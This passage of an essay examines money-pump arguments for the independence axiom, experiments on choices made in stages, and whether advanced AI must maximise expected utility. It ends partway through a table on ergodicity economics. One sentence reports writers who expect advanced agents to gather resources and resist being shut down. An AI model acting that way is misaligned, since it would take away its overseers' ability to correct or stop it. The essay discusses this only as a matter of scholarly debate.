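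A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by working backwards. It sees that after a valid draw it would pay to return to the 3,000 ticket. Buying the 4,000 ticket would therefore just be a more expensive way to get the 3,000 ticket, so it refuses the first trade and loses nothing.

However, it still prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 and would pay extra for a 4,000 ticket that it could not exchange later. Paying for commitment is not yet a money pump, because the agent gets a lottery it prefers to the one it had. But suppose the agent already owns the 4,000 ticket, with a free right to exchange it for the 3,000 ticket after a valid draw. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel that right for a fee of 10.

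The agent predicts that it would use the right. If it turns down the trader, it will in effect have a 25% chance of 3,000. If it pays the trader 10, it will have a 20% chance of 4,000, which it prefers even after the payment. So it pays, although it could have turned down the trader and then not used the right.

| | Pays to cancel the right | Never uses the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets worthless (75%) | −10 | 0 |
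| Valid, 4,000 ticket wins (20%) | 3,990 | 4,000 |
| Valid, 4,000 ticket loses (5%) | −10 | 0 |

We can call this the lock-in pump. Gustafsson, who credits earlier versions to Hammond and the philosopher Katie Steele, considers it much stronger than the switch-back pump because the agent uses foresight throughout. The agent follows a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan would have left it better off whatever happened. One could also describe the fee as a payment for choosing in ignorance, since the agent pays 10 to settle on a ticket before the draw when it could wait and learn the result for free.

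A resolute chooser adopts the plan it judges best at the start and sticks to it. In the switch-back pump, it buys the 4,000 ticket for 10 and refuses to switch back, so it ends up with a lottery it prefers to its original one. In the lock-in pump, it turns down the trader and then doesn't use its right to exchange, so in every case it ends up 10 better off than the sophisticated chooser.

The resolute chooser gives up separability. After a valid draw, it passes up a sure 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000, though it would have taken the 3,000 if offered the same choice without the earlier draw.

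An agent can also escape the money pump by giving up reduction. It might value a two-stage lottery by working out what it would take in the second stage and then valuing a 25% chance of that. Since it prefers the sure 3,000 after the draw, it also prefers the 3,000 ticket before the draw, and it never pays to switch. It would choose the 20% chance of 4,000 only if both options were one-stage lotteries. But a trader could still charge this agent for replacing a two-stage lottery with a one-stage lottery that pays the same amounts with the same chances. Few people in this debate defend giving up reduction, and most of the argument is about separability.

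### Pumping Allais's own choices

The lock-in pump requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another and reverses its preference when both are mixed with a third. Allais's common consequence switch shows how a person ranks 1 million against a 10/11 chance of 5 million only when each is mixed with something else, not on their own, so it doesn't quite fit this description. The pump works on one of the two pairs if, and only if, the person strictly prefers one of these unmixed options to the other.

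Gustafsson therefore uses another pump, adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that needs only Allais's two preferences. The agent owns a ticket that depends on a fair coin:

| | Original ticket | Trader's offer after the toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |
| Tails | 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million | 1 million for sure |

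An agent with Allais's preferences will accept the trader's offer whichever way the coin lands, so the trader can charge 20 for it. Before the toss, the original ticket gives a 50% chance of 1 million, a 5% chance of 5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Accepting the offer after either result leaves these overall chances the same, so the agent will pay 20 and gain nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so if the trader offers before the toss to make the original ticket permanent for 10, it pays, even though it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

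Some violations are harder to exploit because mixing makes the agent indifferent instead of reversing its preference. This is still a violation, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a strict preference to remain strict after mixing. Suppose an agent prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but is indifferent between the two tickets before the draw. It then has no reason to pay to lock in either ticket.

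Gustafsson deals with this case by lowering the 3,000 to, say, 2,999. If the drop is small enough, the agent still prefers the sure amount after the draw. Before the draw, a 25% chance of 2,999 is worse than a 25% chance of 3,000, which is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000, so the agent now strictly prefers the 4,000 ticket and the lock-in pump works again.

This step assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that making a possible prize worse always makes the lottery worse. An agent that ranks lotteries only by their worst possible outcome violates the last assumption. It is indifferent between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 25% chance of 2,999, since it could get nothing either way. To criticise this agent, one has to defend that assumption separately. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues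 more generally that versions of independence differ in how much they support expected utility and in what one must assume to defend them.

### Whether past risks can matter

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that it is wrong to impose separability on an agent that violates independence. For such an agent, the value of what happens in one branch depends on what might have happened in the others. The agent has no reason to stop caring about those other branches once chance has ruled them out, because the risk it bore still matters to it.

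On this view, the agent in the switch-back pump should still consider the 75% chance of nothing, even after a valid draw has ruled it out. It then compares the same two lotteries as before, a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and keeps the 4,000 ticket. It has no wish to switch, so it doesn't have to resist temptation.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is just as good as either. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what was still possible, she would agree, and would keep tossing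 forever. Any sensible mother would refuse because Benjamin had already had his chance.

Gustafsson accepts that the mother is rational but denies that she violates separability. She cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it as a favour. Once the outcomes include fairness, the mother can refuse to toss again even if she considers only what is still possible.

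Gustafsson argues that the gambler can't use the same defence and count a missed sure 3,000 as part of the outcome, because there are limits to what an agent can rationally care about. Once a plan no longer offers anything the agent wants, having adopted it earlier is no reason to follow it. Likewise, caring about having been exploited means caring about a sunk cost, since the chance to keep the original ticket for free is already gone. These limits don't rule out caring about fairness to a child.

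The distinction is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on a judgement about what people should want. Money pumps are attractive because they seem to show that preferences are irrational from their structure alone, and Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. If such judgements are allowed, a defender of the Allais preferences can reply that it's reasonable to care about the security one gave up.

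Hammond's position has a related difficulty. He says that anything relevant to a decision can be included in its consequences, even a resolution the agent made earlier. He admits that this would make consequentialism a tautology, and would prefer to argue about which consequences matter. But his theorem requires every outcome to be available at the end of every possible tree, and an outcome such as "3,000, having kept my resolution" can't occur in a tree where the agent never made one. The more the descriptions of outcomes include, the fewer trees are possible, and the trees needed for the proof may not be among them. Gustafsson notes the same effect on his own pumps.

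### Whether an agent can rationally stick to a plan

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, also rejects separability. Machina's agent follows its original plan because its later preferences take past risks into account and so still favour the plan. McClennen's resolute chooser follows the plan because it adopted that plan, and would choose differently if it had made no plan. McClennen argues that the agent does better overall by coordinating its choices over time than by letting each later self choose alone.

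Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them. In the version closest to ordinary willpower, the agent follows the plan although it now prefers not to. After a valid draw, it keeps the gamble even though it would rather have the sure 3,000, all things considered. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational. If the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, nothing is left to justify choosing the option it likes less.

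A defender could answer that the agent benefits from being an agent that sticks to its plans. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer applies when the agent has to act. The plan was better than the alternatives available at the start, but the alternative is now a sure 3,000, which the agent prefers to what it would get under the plan.

In another version, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants the 3,000. This would protect its money, but Gustafsson sees it as conceding that the original preferences were flawed, since the agent had to replace them to avoid exploitation. In a further version, the agent cannot deviate from a plan once it has adopted it. Gustafsson answers that if the agent can bind itself, the decision tree should show binding as a separate option. A trader could then charge for that option,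 or it could be expensive for other reasons, and an agent that finds it too expensive still faces the original problem.

These replies are convincing when the agent treats its plan as a tool for getting what it will want later, but less so against someone who denies that later preferences override the plan. In the lock-in pump, the resolute chooser ends up 10 richer than the sophisticated one in every possible case. It seems strange to object that violating independence leads to needless losses and then criticise the one chooser that avoids them. Gustafsson answers that he is defending the argument about rational preferences, not predicting who will lose money. But this makes his case depend less on the loss and more on the principle that a rational agent never acts against its present preferences.

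### Buchak's defence of caring about risk

Buchak defends a version of rank-dependent utility that she calls risk-weighted expected utility. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that the weights express how much it matters to do well in the worst cases compared with the best, and that a rational agent may decide this for itself. Two people may agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, and still reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of disaster is worth accepting.

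Her theory permits Allais's choices. Let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let w(p) = p², which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the first pair the safer option is worth 1 and the riskier one 0.990. In the second pair they are worth 0.012 and 0.020. The agent makes the switch, so the coin-toss pump applies to it. (The lock-in pump with 3,000 and 4,000 doesn't, because this weighting function never produces a common ratio switch.)

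The philosopher R. A. Briggs presses this objection in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), arguing that the preferences Buchak permits can lead an agent to adopt a dominated strategy when choices come in sequence. Buchak can't easily escape the coin-toss pump by rejecting its other assumptions. The pump requires the agent to prefer a ticket to the same ticket with a fee attached, and Gustafsson points out that Buchak accepts an even stronger dominance principle. A defender of her theory can be resolute and give up separability, or be sophisticated and accept that caring about risk will occasionally lead to a loss. Gustafsson cites Buchak's book and the philosopher David Gauthier for the version of resolute choice in which agents act against their present preferences.

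The sophisticated option is defensible because at each point the agent does the best it can given what it will do later. It is like someone who pays a small fee to stop a relative from changing a shared booking, and having a relative with different tastes doesn't make that person irrational. But the agent is odd because it has to treat its own later self as a rival, even though that self has the same preferences between lotteries and the information it expected to have.

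Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). They argue that prizes such as 1 million are not final outcomes, because how well a millionaire's life goes is itself uncertain. The sure option in Allais's first pair is therefore a lottery over possible lives. When they describe the choices this way, Buchak's theory tends to recommend the riskier option in the first pair, so it no longer permits the switch between pairs that it was supposed to allow.

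For example, suppose we give the agent above, with w(p) = p², some background risk by adding a random amount of utility to every outcome, to represent the rest of the agent's life. If this amount is normally distributed and independent of the lottery, the agent chooses the riskier option in both pairs once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.09, or 9% of the difference in utility between nothing and 1 million. The 1% chance of getting nothing no longer stands out, because the background risk already makes bad outcomes possible. Other weighting functions may need more background risk, so this doesn't refute Buchak's theory, but it makes the theory harder to defend by pointing to the Allais choices.

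The problem also affects resolute choice. If past risks and unrealised branches matter, it is hard to say why only those since the start of the trader's game should count. An agent that evaluated plans for its whole life would include all the background uncertainty, and its choices in Allais's tests could then look much like those of an expected utility maximiser. An agent that evaluates each gamble separately needs a reason for where it sets the boundaries and a way to handle gambles that overlap.

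### What the pump establishes

Money pumps work against agents that violate independence but satisfy reduction and separability. Naive agents lose money in the switch-back pump, and sophisticated agents lose it in the lock-in or coin-toss pump. The pumps do not work against Machina's agent, for whom past risks still count, or against a resolute chooser that can keep to its plan.

So for anyone who doesn't already accept separability, the pump doesn't prove that rationality requires independence. Separability is very close to the axiom. The axiom is that what would happen if a coin landed tails shouldn't affect a choice that matters only if it lands heads. Separability is the same claim about a coin that has already landed. Many people find separability more obvious, which is why the argument has some force. Someone who thinks, like Allais, that chances can complement each other may reject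 both for the same reason.

Rejecting separability is also demanding in practice. The resolute chooser must be able to turn down an option it would otherwise take, even when nothing external enforces its plan. Machina's agent must remember which risks it has run, since two agents with the same tastes and remaining options may need to choose differently. An agent that can do neither must comply with the axiom or accept that a trader who knows its preferences can sometimes take its money and give it nothing in return.

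## Experiments on choices made in stages

The switch-back and lock-in pumps work only on agents who violate the independence axiom but satisfy reduction and separability, and who therefore violate dynamic consistency. Experimenters can find out which of the three premises people violate by offering the same lotteries in different arrangements.

### Splitting the common ratio test into stages

Kahneman and Tversky tried one such arrangement in 1979. Their subjects had a 75% chance of getting nothing in the first stage and a 25% chance of reaching a second, where they would receive either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose between these two options before the first stage. By reduction, this choice is equivalent to the second pair of the standard test, in which only 35% took the safer option. Yet 78% chose the 3,000, about as many as in the first pair. The subjects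 seem to have ignored the first stage, which violates reduction. Someone who makes the same choice after the first stage never pays to switch tickets.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, gave different versions of the problem to different groups, with real money. With Kahneman and Tversky's prizes, the logic of such a design is as follows:

| Version | What people decide |
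| --- | --- |
| First pair | 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Choice after the draw | The same, but only if they survive a 75% risk of getting nothing |
| Choice before the draw | The same, but they commit themselves before facing the risk |
| Second pair | A 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, in one stage |

A common ratio effect is a difference between choices in the first version and the last, so choices must differ between at least one pair of adjacent versions. A difference between the first two violates separability. A difference between the middle two violates what Cubitt and colleagues call timing independence, which requires the same choice before and after the draw. Timing independence is close to dynamic consistency, but the experimenter tests it by comparing two groups, whereas dynamic consistency concerns one person's plan and their later choice. A difference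 between the last two violates reduction, unless people are only reacting to how the problem is presented.

Timing independence was the premise that failed. This weakens the case that people who violate the independence axiom are safe from money pumps, because money pumps depend on such changes of mind.

### Risks that people have already survived

Machina's defence of violating the axiom depends on people giving up separability. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) note that three earlier experiments, including the one from 1998, had found more evidence against other principles than against separability. They then tested separability on its own with 377 people in Nottingham.

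Participants chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose immediately. A second group first had to click one of eight squares, six of which ended the game with nothing. A third had to click six of eight squares, one at a time, without hitting the single losing square. The second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice. Each person faced only one task for real money, so only 96 of the 329 people in these two groups got to choose.

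| Earlier risks | People who chose | Took the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48 | 56% |
| One | 50 | 48% |
| Six | 46 | 52% |

The differences are well within chance. They might mean little if the participants had obeyed the independence axiom, but most of them didn't. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 54% gambled in a typical first pair and 88% did when the winning chances were a fifth as large. If everyone kept counting the risk they had survived, as Machina's agent does, about 88% of the survivors should have gambled, but 50% did.

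The test could have missed a smaller effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 11, so a minority of the violators may have chosen as Machina suggests. Two effects may also have cancelled out, since psychologists have found that people in a good mood take fewer serious risks, and surviving might put people in a good mood. But in that case six narrow escapes should have made people more cautious than one did, and they didn't. Only 4 of the 144 people who chose mentioned the past when they explained their choice.

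### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to classify individuals. They gave 50 students in York 12 decision problems, one of which worked like this:

1. The student can take a ticket with a 25% chance of £31 that otherwise pays £1, or can go on.
2. A student who goes on has a 75% chance of getting nothing.
3. Otherwise, the student chooses between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50.

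Suppose a student has common ratio preferences and prefers a 20% chance of £50 to the ticket. A naive student goes on to get that chance but then takes the £30, and so ends up with a 25% chance of £30 and otherwise nothing, which is £1 worse than the ticket in every case. This is essentially the switch-back pump with a fee of £1. A sophisticated student foresees the change of mind and takes the ticket, while a resolute student goes on and gambles for the £50.

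The students also bid for the right to play each problem. Hey and Lotito fitted naive, resolute and sophisticated versions of rank-dependent utility to each student's 12 choices and 12 bids. The naive version fitted best for 25 students, the resolute version for 20 and the sophisticated version for 5.

Some of these labels have very little support. Hey and Lotito present one student as naive, but their formula gives a 34% probability that the student is naive and 33% for each of the other types.

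Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task. Each of 71 people in Rome divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. The computer then drew one side, and the person divided the money placed there between two further outcomes. Everyone did this 27 times with different probabilities.

The types behave differently here too. In one problem, Left has a 60% chance, and the more likely outcome on each side then also has a 60% chance. At the start, someone with a certain set of rank-dependent preferences prefers to put €25.55 on Left and then €18.33 of that on the more likely outcome there. If Left comes up, the resolute person follows this plan, while the naive person now prefers to split the money evenly, with €12.78 on each outcome. The sophisticated person anticipates this change and puts only €20 on Left. Hey and Panaccione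 added a myopic type, who treats the first draw as if it were the last.

The distinctions matter only for people who depart from expected utility. The table covers those whose estimated probability weighting was clearly nonlinear.

| | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hey and Lotito | 28 | 54% | 43% | 4% | Not included |
| Hey and Panaccione | 35 | 6% | 69% | 20% | 6% |

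In the full Rome sample, no type fitted significantly better than all the others for about half of the people.

Other experiments don't settle the matter. Nebout and Willinger (2014), in *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?*, found that most people who violated expected utility were dynamically consistent. Georgalos (2016) studied investment choices with unknown odds and found that most of the people affected by the unknown odds were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, also used unknown odds and found that a significant proportion of people avoided inconsistency by being resolute, sophisticated or expected utility maximisers. So the most common type was naive in York, resolute in Rome and sophisticated in Georgalos's experiment. I am wary of generalising from any of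 these shares to people as a whole.

 

The large share of resolute people in York and Rome is also hard to reconcile with the Nottingham result. Resolute people violate separability, so if 43% to 69% of the violators in Nottingham had been resolute, the survivors should have gambled about 15 to 24 percentage points more often than the people who chose straight away. The results may differ because people need an occasion to form a plan. The York students had 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four problems, which Hey and Lotito suspect made them more resolute. In Nottingham, people faced the task once and had nothing to decide until they had survived.

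Another difficulty is that the experimenters in York and Rome paid people for one problem drawn at random. Cubitt and colleagues avoided this method because it turns the whole experiment into one large decision tree. A thoroughly resolute person would make a single plan for all 27 problems in Rome, so their choices in one problem could depend on the others. The classification assumes that people stick to a plan within a problem but treat each problem separately. It also assumes that rank-dependent utility describes people's preferences.

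Obeying the axiom in single choices doesn't guarantee consistency over time. In *When Allais meets Ulysses*, Nebout and Dubois (2014) gave the same people both one-stage and multi-stage problems, and more than a quarter of them satisfied independence while violating two of the three premises of Hammond's theorem. The theorem allows this because two violations can offset each other.

### Whether violators lose money

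The £1 trap in York is the closest of these experiments to a money pump. If the classification is roughly right, about half of the clear violators would fall into it. That figure is an inference from fitted models, not a count of the students who went on and then took the £30.

The lock-in pump works only on people who will pay to give up a later choice. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, measured something close to this by having 40 students bid for three versions of each problem. In one problem, the options were a 30% chance of £4 and a 24% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when the choice came after the first draw, £2.42 when students had to commit themselves before it, and £3.92 when the problem had a single stage. The other two problems gave the same pattern. So these students would have paid to keep the later choice, and few would have paid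 a trader to cancel it.

A trader could still have made money from the students in another way, by charging them to move from one of the first two versions to the other. Both versions make the same lotteries available, so a student who would choose the same option in both gains nothing from the move. However, the bids are a poor guide to what people would really pay. In one problem the average bid was £7.77, although the better option was worth only £2.40 on average.

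Gambling offers evidence from outside such artificial problems. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) found in both laboratory and field data that people plan to stop after losses but then chase their losses and cut their gains short, which leaves them significantly worse off by their own preferences. People were also more willing to take a risk when they could commit to their plan, so some of them apparently expected to break it otherwise. This shows that dynamic inconsistency can be harmful, but not that violating independence causes it. People could abandon a plan only because the point from which they judge gains and losses has moved.

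People who violate the axiom therefore don't reliably suffer the loss that the money-pump argument predicts. Resolute people avoid it, and so do people who look only at the second stage both before and after the draw. But the evidence is too mixed to conclude that most violators are safe. The Nottingham survivors ignored past risks, and in the 1998 experiment, the timing of a choice mattered. Some people probably combine these habits in a way that a trader could exploit.

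### Experience and markets

If violations cost money, people might learn to avoid them. Harman (2015) studied Allais-type choices in which people learned about the gambles by trying them repeatedly, and some still switched. In Harman's model, people who switch explore less than those who choose consistently, and they move to the gamble after a rare outcome surprises them. More exploration might therefore reduce switching. But people who have seen different outcomes may also have different beliefs about the odds, so a switch here doesn't necessarily violate independence.

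The choices of the Zurich students and of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers show that neither repetition nor professional experience is enough to remove the violations.

A market can discipline people who violate independence only if someone offers them the right trades in the right order, which requires knowing their preferences. The York experiment presented students with the trap directly, but the penalty for falling into it was small. On average, one student in five played one of the 12 problems for money, and three of the 12 contained the trap. A student who fell for it every time would have had an expected loss of about 5 pence. People might learn faster if the losses were larger. But in a real market they might also find the trap harder to see, since a trader wouldn't show them a diagram with all the probabilities marked.

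## The argument that advanced agents must maximise expected utility

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility even though people don't. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an argument for this in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it in the essay on Arbital. It has four steps:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept a needless loss in some situations. It will follow one plan although another available plan would have left it better off by its own standards.
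2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not accept needless losses.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the axioms.
4. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

Many writers add that such agents would probably gather resources and resist being shut down. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than step 4. He treats expected utility as the best guess for now about how a very capable machine would look to us, at least roughly, if we couldn't catch it defeating its own aims.

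### Whether a theorem supports the first step

Part of Yudkowsky's case is about using resources efficiently, and it involves no trader or risk. Suppose a hospital administrator only wants to save as many lives as possible. If the hospital pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, it could save more lives by moving the money. An administrator who makes every such improvement will behave as if a life had a consistent price in dollars (apart from complications when options are too large for the budget). This is a good argument about any agent that uses its resources efficiently, but it covers trade-offs between sure outcomes, and independence is about choices involving risk.

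For risky choices, the essay uses a version of the switch-back pump, which works only on naive choosers. Yudkowsky says the real argument is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Roughly, a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world.

The theorem is less help with independence than it seems. Suppose an agent can stake 1 unit of utility on how a coin will land, and gets 3 back if it is right:

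| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | +2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | +2 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 |

Neither bet dominates staying out, because each bet can lose. Yet staying out never maximises expected utility, because one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever probability the agent gives to heads. To show that staying out is dominated, we have to let the agent pick its bet with a second, fair coin. It then has an even chance of +2 or −1 however the first coin lands, averaging 0.5. But an agent that cares most about the worst outcome won't value that gamble at 0.5. Wald's theorem scores policies by their averages in each state, so it assumes expected utility for known probabilities, which is what the independence axiom was supposed to justify.

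The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, if the term means theorems that prove step 1. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to expected utility but don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain beliefs lead to bets that are sure to lose, constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Wald's theorem assumes that the agent already has a complete and transitive ranking. Gustafsson's money pumps come closer, but they rely on premises one can reject, and the pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness.

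Thornley argues mainly against completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This is a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, since an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. A trader could try to exploit an agent with such a gap by offering it the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. But the agent can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album, which it likes no less than the egg, so it never has to act against a preference.

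The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that nobody states every assumption when describing a theorem in words. Wald's theorem does imply that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated policy, and Shah thinks leaving out the condition is harmless. Thornley answered that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Yudkowsky replied that a trader can push an agent with gaps in its preferences in whichever direction completes the money pump, since the agent has no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy objects at the second trade. Others argue that the policy gradually fills in the gaps, so an agent with a long enough history behaves as if its preferences were complete.

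Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, but this policy doesn't help an agent that violates only independence. To stick to its plan after a valid draw, an agent with common ratio preferences has to turn down a sure 3,000 that it would rather have. An agent with a gap in its preferences never has to turn down something it would rather have, so Thornley can defend the policy for gaps and still reject resolute choice.

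### Whether maximising expected utility predicts anything

Shah points out that even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion rules out nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So coherence alone doesn't imply that an AI system will pursue goals or be dangerous. The same freedom to choose what utilities are assigned to lets a defender of the axiom explain away Allais's choices by describing outcomes more finely.

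Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the likelihood of a behaviour matters, not its logical possibility. A creature with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if an observer may be able to make sense of its twitching. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than at the start, for a membership without morning classes. Although some strange utility function fits these trades, an assistant that simply wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, is wasting money by its own standards. Correcting the inconsistency would probably make it better at getting what it already wanted, and would be very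 unlikely to make it value twitching.

Grace doesn't claim that this pressure is strong. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that must hold before an agent will make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to justify the effort. The agent must also respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent, rather than accepting the loss because each trade was good. Alternatively, its designers could make it coherent, or competition could remove incoherent agents.

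The philosopher Adam Bales examined step 2 in more detail in 2023 and concluded that advanced AI probably won't avoid every kind of exploitation. Immunity is only useful against exploitation that might really happen. To exploit an agent, a trader must know its preferences, have the right goods and want to exploit it. Such a trader could also cheat a perfect expected utility maximiser by lying to it or by knowing more about the market. Immunity also has drawbacks, because nobody can calculate expected utilities over very detailed descriptions of the world, and effort put into consistency could go into other skills. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can make a board prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every member's preferences are consistent.

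Bales also notes that there is no proper money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it gets something in return. Bales still accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them.

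This seems a reasonable conclusion in general, but the case for it is weaker for independence than for transitivity. Someone with cyclic preferences can lose money in three ordinary swaps. A trader exploiting a violation of independence has to make offers both before and after a chance event, or sell the agent a way to commit to a later choice in advance. More importantly, an agent can stop the losses without adopting the axiom.

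### Keeping the plan and dropping the axiom

Kendiukhov (2026) defends this second way out in *On Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before they found consistent geometries without it. Kendiukhov argues that an agent can avoid the money pumps by giving up separability and keeping to its plan, as McClennen's resolute chooser does, and concludes that we should abandon expected utility as an account of humans, AI systems and possible superintelligences.

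One commenter supports this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the traveller only if the driver expects to be paid in town. An agent that considers only what is still possible would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver, who foresees this, leaves it in the desert. Such an agent would want to become one that keeps its commitments. The same reasoning applies to an agent with common ratio preferences that can modify itself. Before the draw, it prefers the 4,000 ticket, so it would choose to make itself keep that ticket. If it changed its preferences to fit the axiom, it could lose the plan it likes best. The pressure that Grace describes may therefore produce resolute agents as easily as expected utility maximisers.

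In the comments, Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. Kendiukhov replied that the agent has one preference throughout, about the whole course of events, and that this preference favours the same action at every point. That answers the dilemma, but it describes Machina's agent, for whom past risks still count, not McClennen's. Thornley also pointed out that sophisticated choosers can be money-pumped. The post had denied this, and Kendiukhov added a correction.

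Kendiukhov's second argument is that rank-dependent utility, prospect theory and several other theories all relax independence, which suggests that the axiom is too strong. But as Thornley noted, most of these theories describe how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likewise treats descriptive alternatives separately from theories of how people ought to choose. Economists relaxed independence because people violate it in experiments, so the agreement among these theories reflects that same evidence and adds little to the case that violations are rational.

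Kendiukhov's post defends Allais's choices by arguing that someone with a large safety net can safely take risks, so the part that two lotteries share can reasonably affect the choice between them. A critic pointed out that people do the reverse in Allais's test, where they play safe when the shared part pays 1 million and gamble when it pays nothing. The critic also objected that the post gives no rule for how the shared part should change a choice. Without one, "consider the whole lottery" is equally compatible with the standard switch and its reverse, and doesn't explain why either is right.

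Another commenter proposed a way to test whether disappointment causes the switch. The prizes would go to a charity, and the person choosing would never learn the result, so they could not regret giving up a sure million and getting nothing. Neither the commenter nor Thornley knew of a study that had tried this.

### Updateless agents

Kendiukhov sees support for dropping the axiom in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. After seeing a coin land heads, an ordinary agent updates and ignores the worlds where the coin landed tails. An updateless agent chooses a policy from the standpoint it had before learning anything, and follows that policy whatever it later observes.

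Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, an ordinary agent keeps its money, since paying can't bring it anything. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero.

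Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of idealised agents, connected independence to updating in a 2022 comment. According to Garrabrant, every known derivation of a utility function from axioms assumes that the agent updates, meaning that it stops caring about worlds it has ruled out. The coin-toss argument for independence also depends on this assumption, so it loses its force if a rational agent may keep caring about the world where the coin landed the other way.

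But the agent in the example does maximise expected utility, because it applies the formula to policies. A commenter makes this reply under Kendiukhov's post, arguing that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence at a single decision but obeys the axiom when it ranks whole policies. Dai's original version of updateless decision theory also used expected utility, though only as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics.

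The reply is correct about that version of the theory, and it shows that an agent can give up separability without giving up independence. But an updateless agent could also rank policies in a way that violates independence, and it would avoid the money pumps by keeping to its policy. Updateless choice therefore removes the usual penalty for violating the axiom without giving the agent any reason to violate it. An advanced AI that chooses this way might satisfy independence or violate it, whereas the original argument was supposed to rule out violation.

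### Ergodicity economics

Kendiukhov's favourite example of a rational agent that doesn't satisfy the axiom comes from ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. The programme starts from bets that multiply a person's wealth. Suppose each toss of a fair coin raises the amount staked by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average result is a 5% gain. But a win and a loss multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who stakes everything on every toss will almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the long run.

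| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth after 100 tosses | Typical (median) wealth after 100 tosses |
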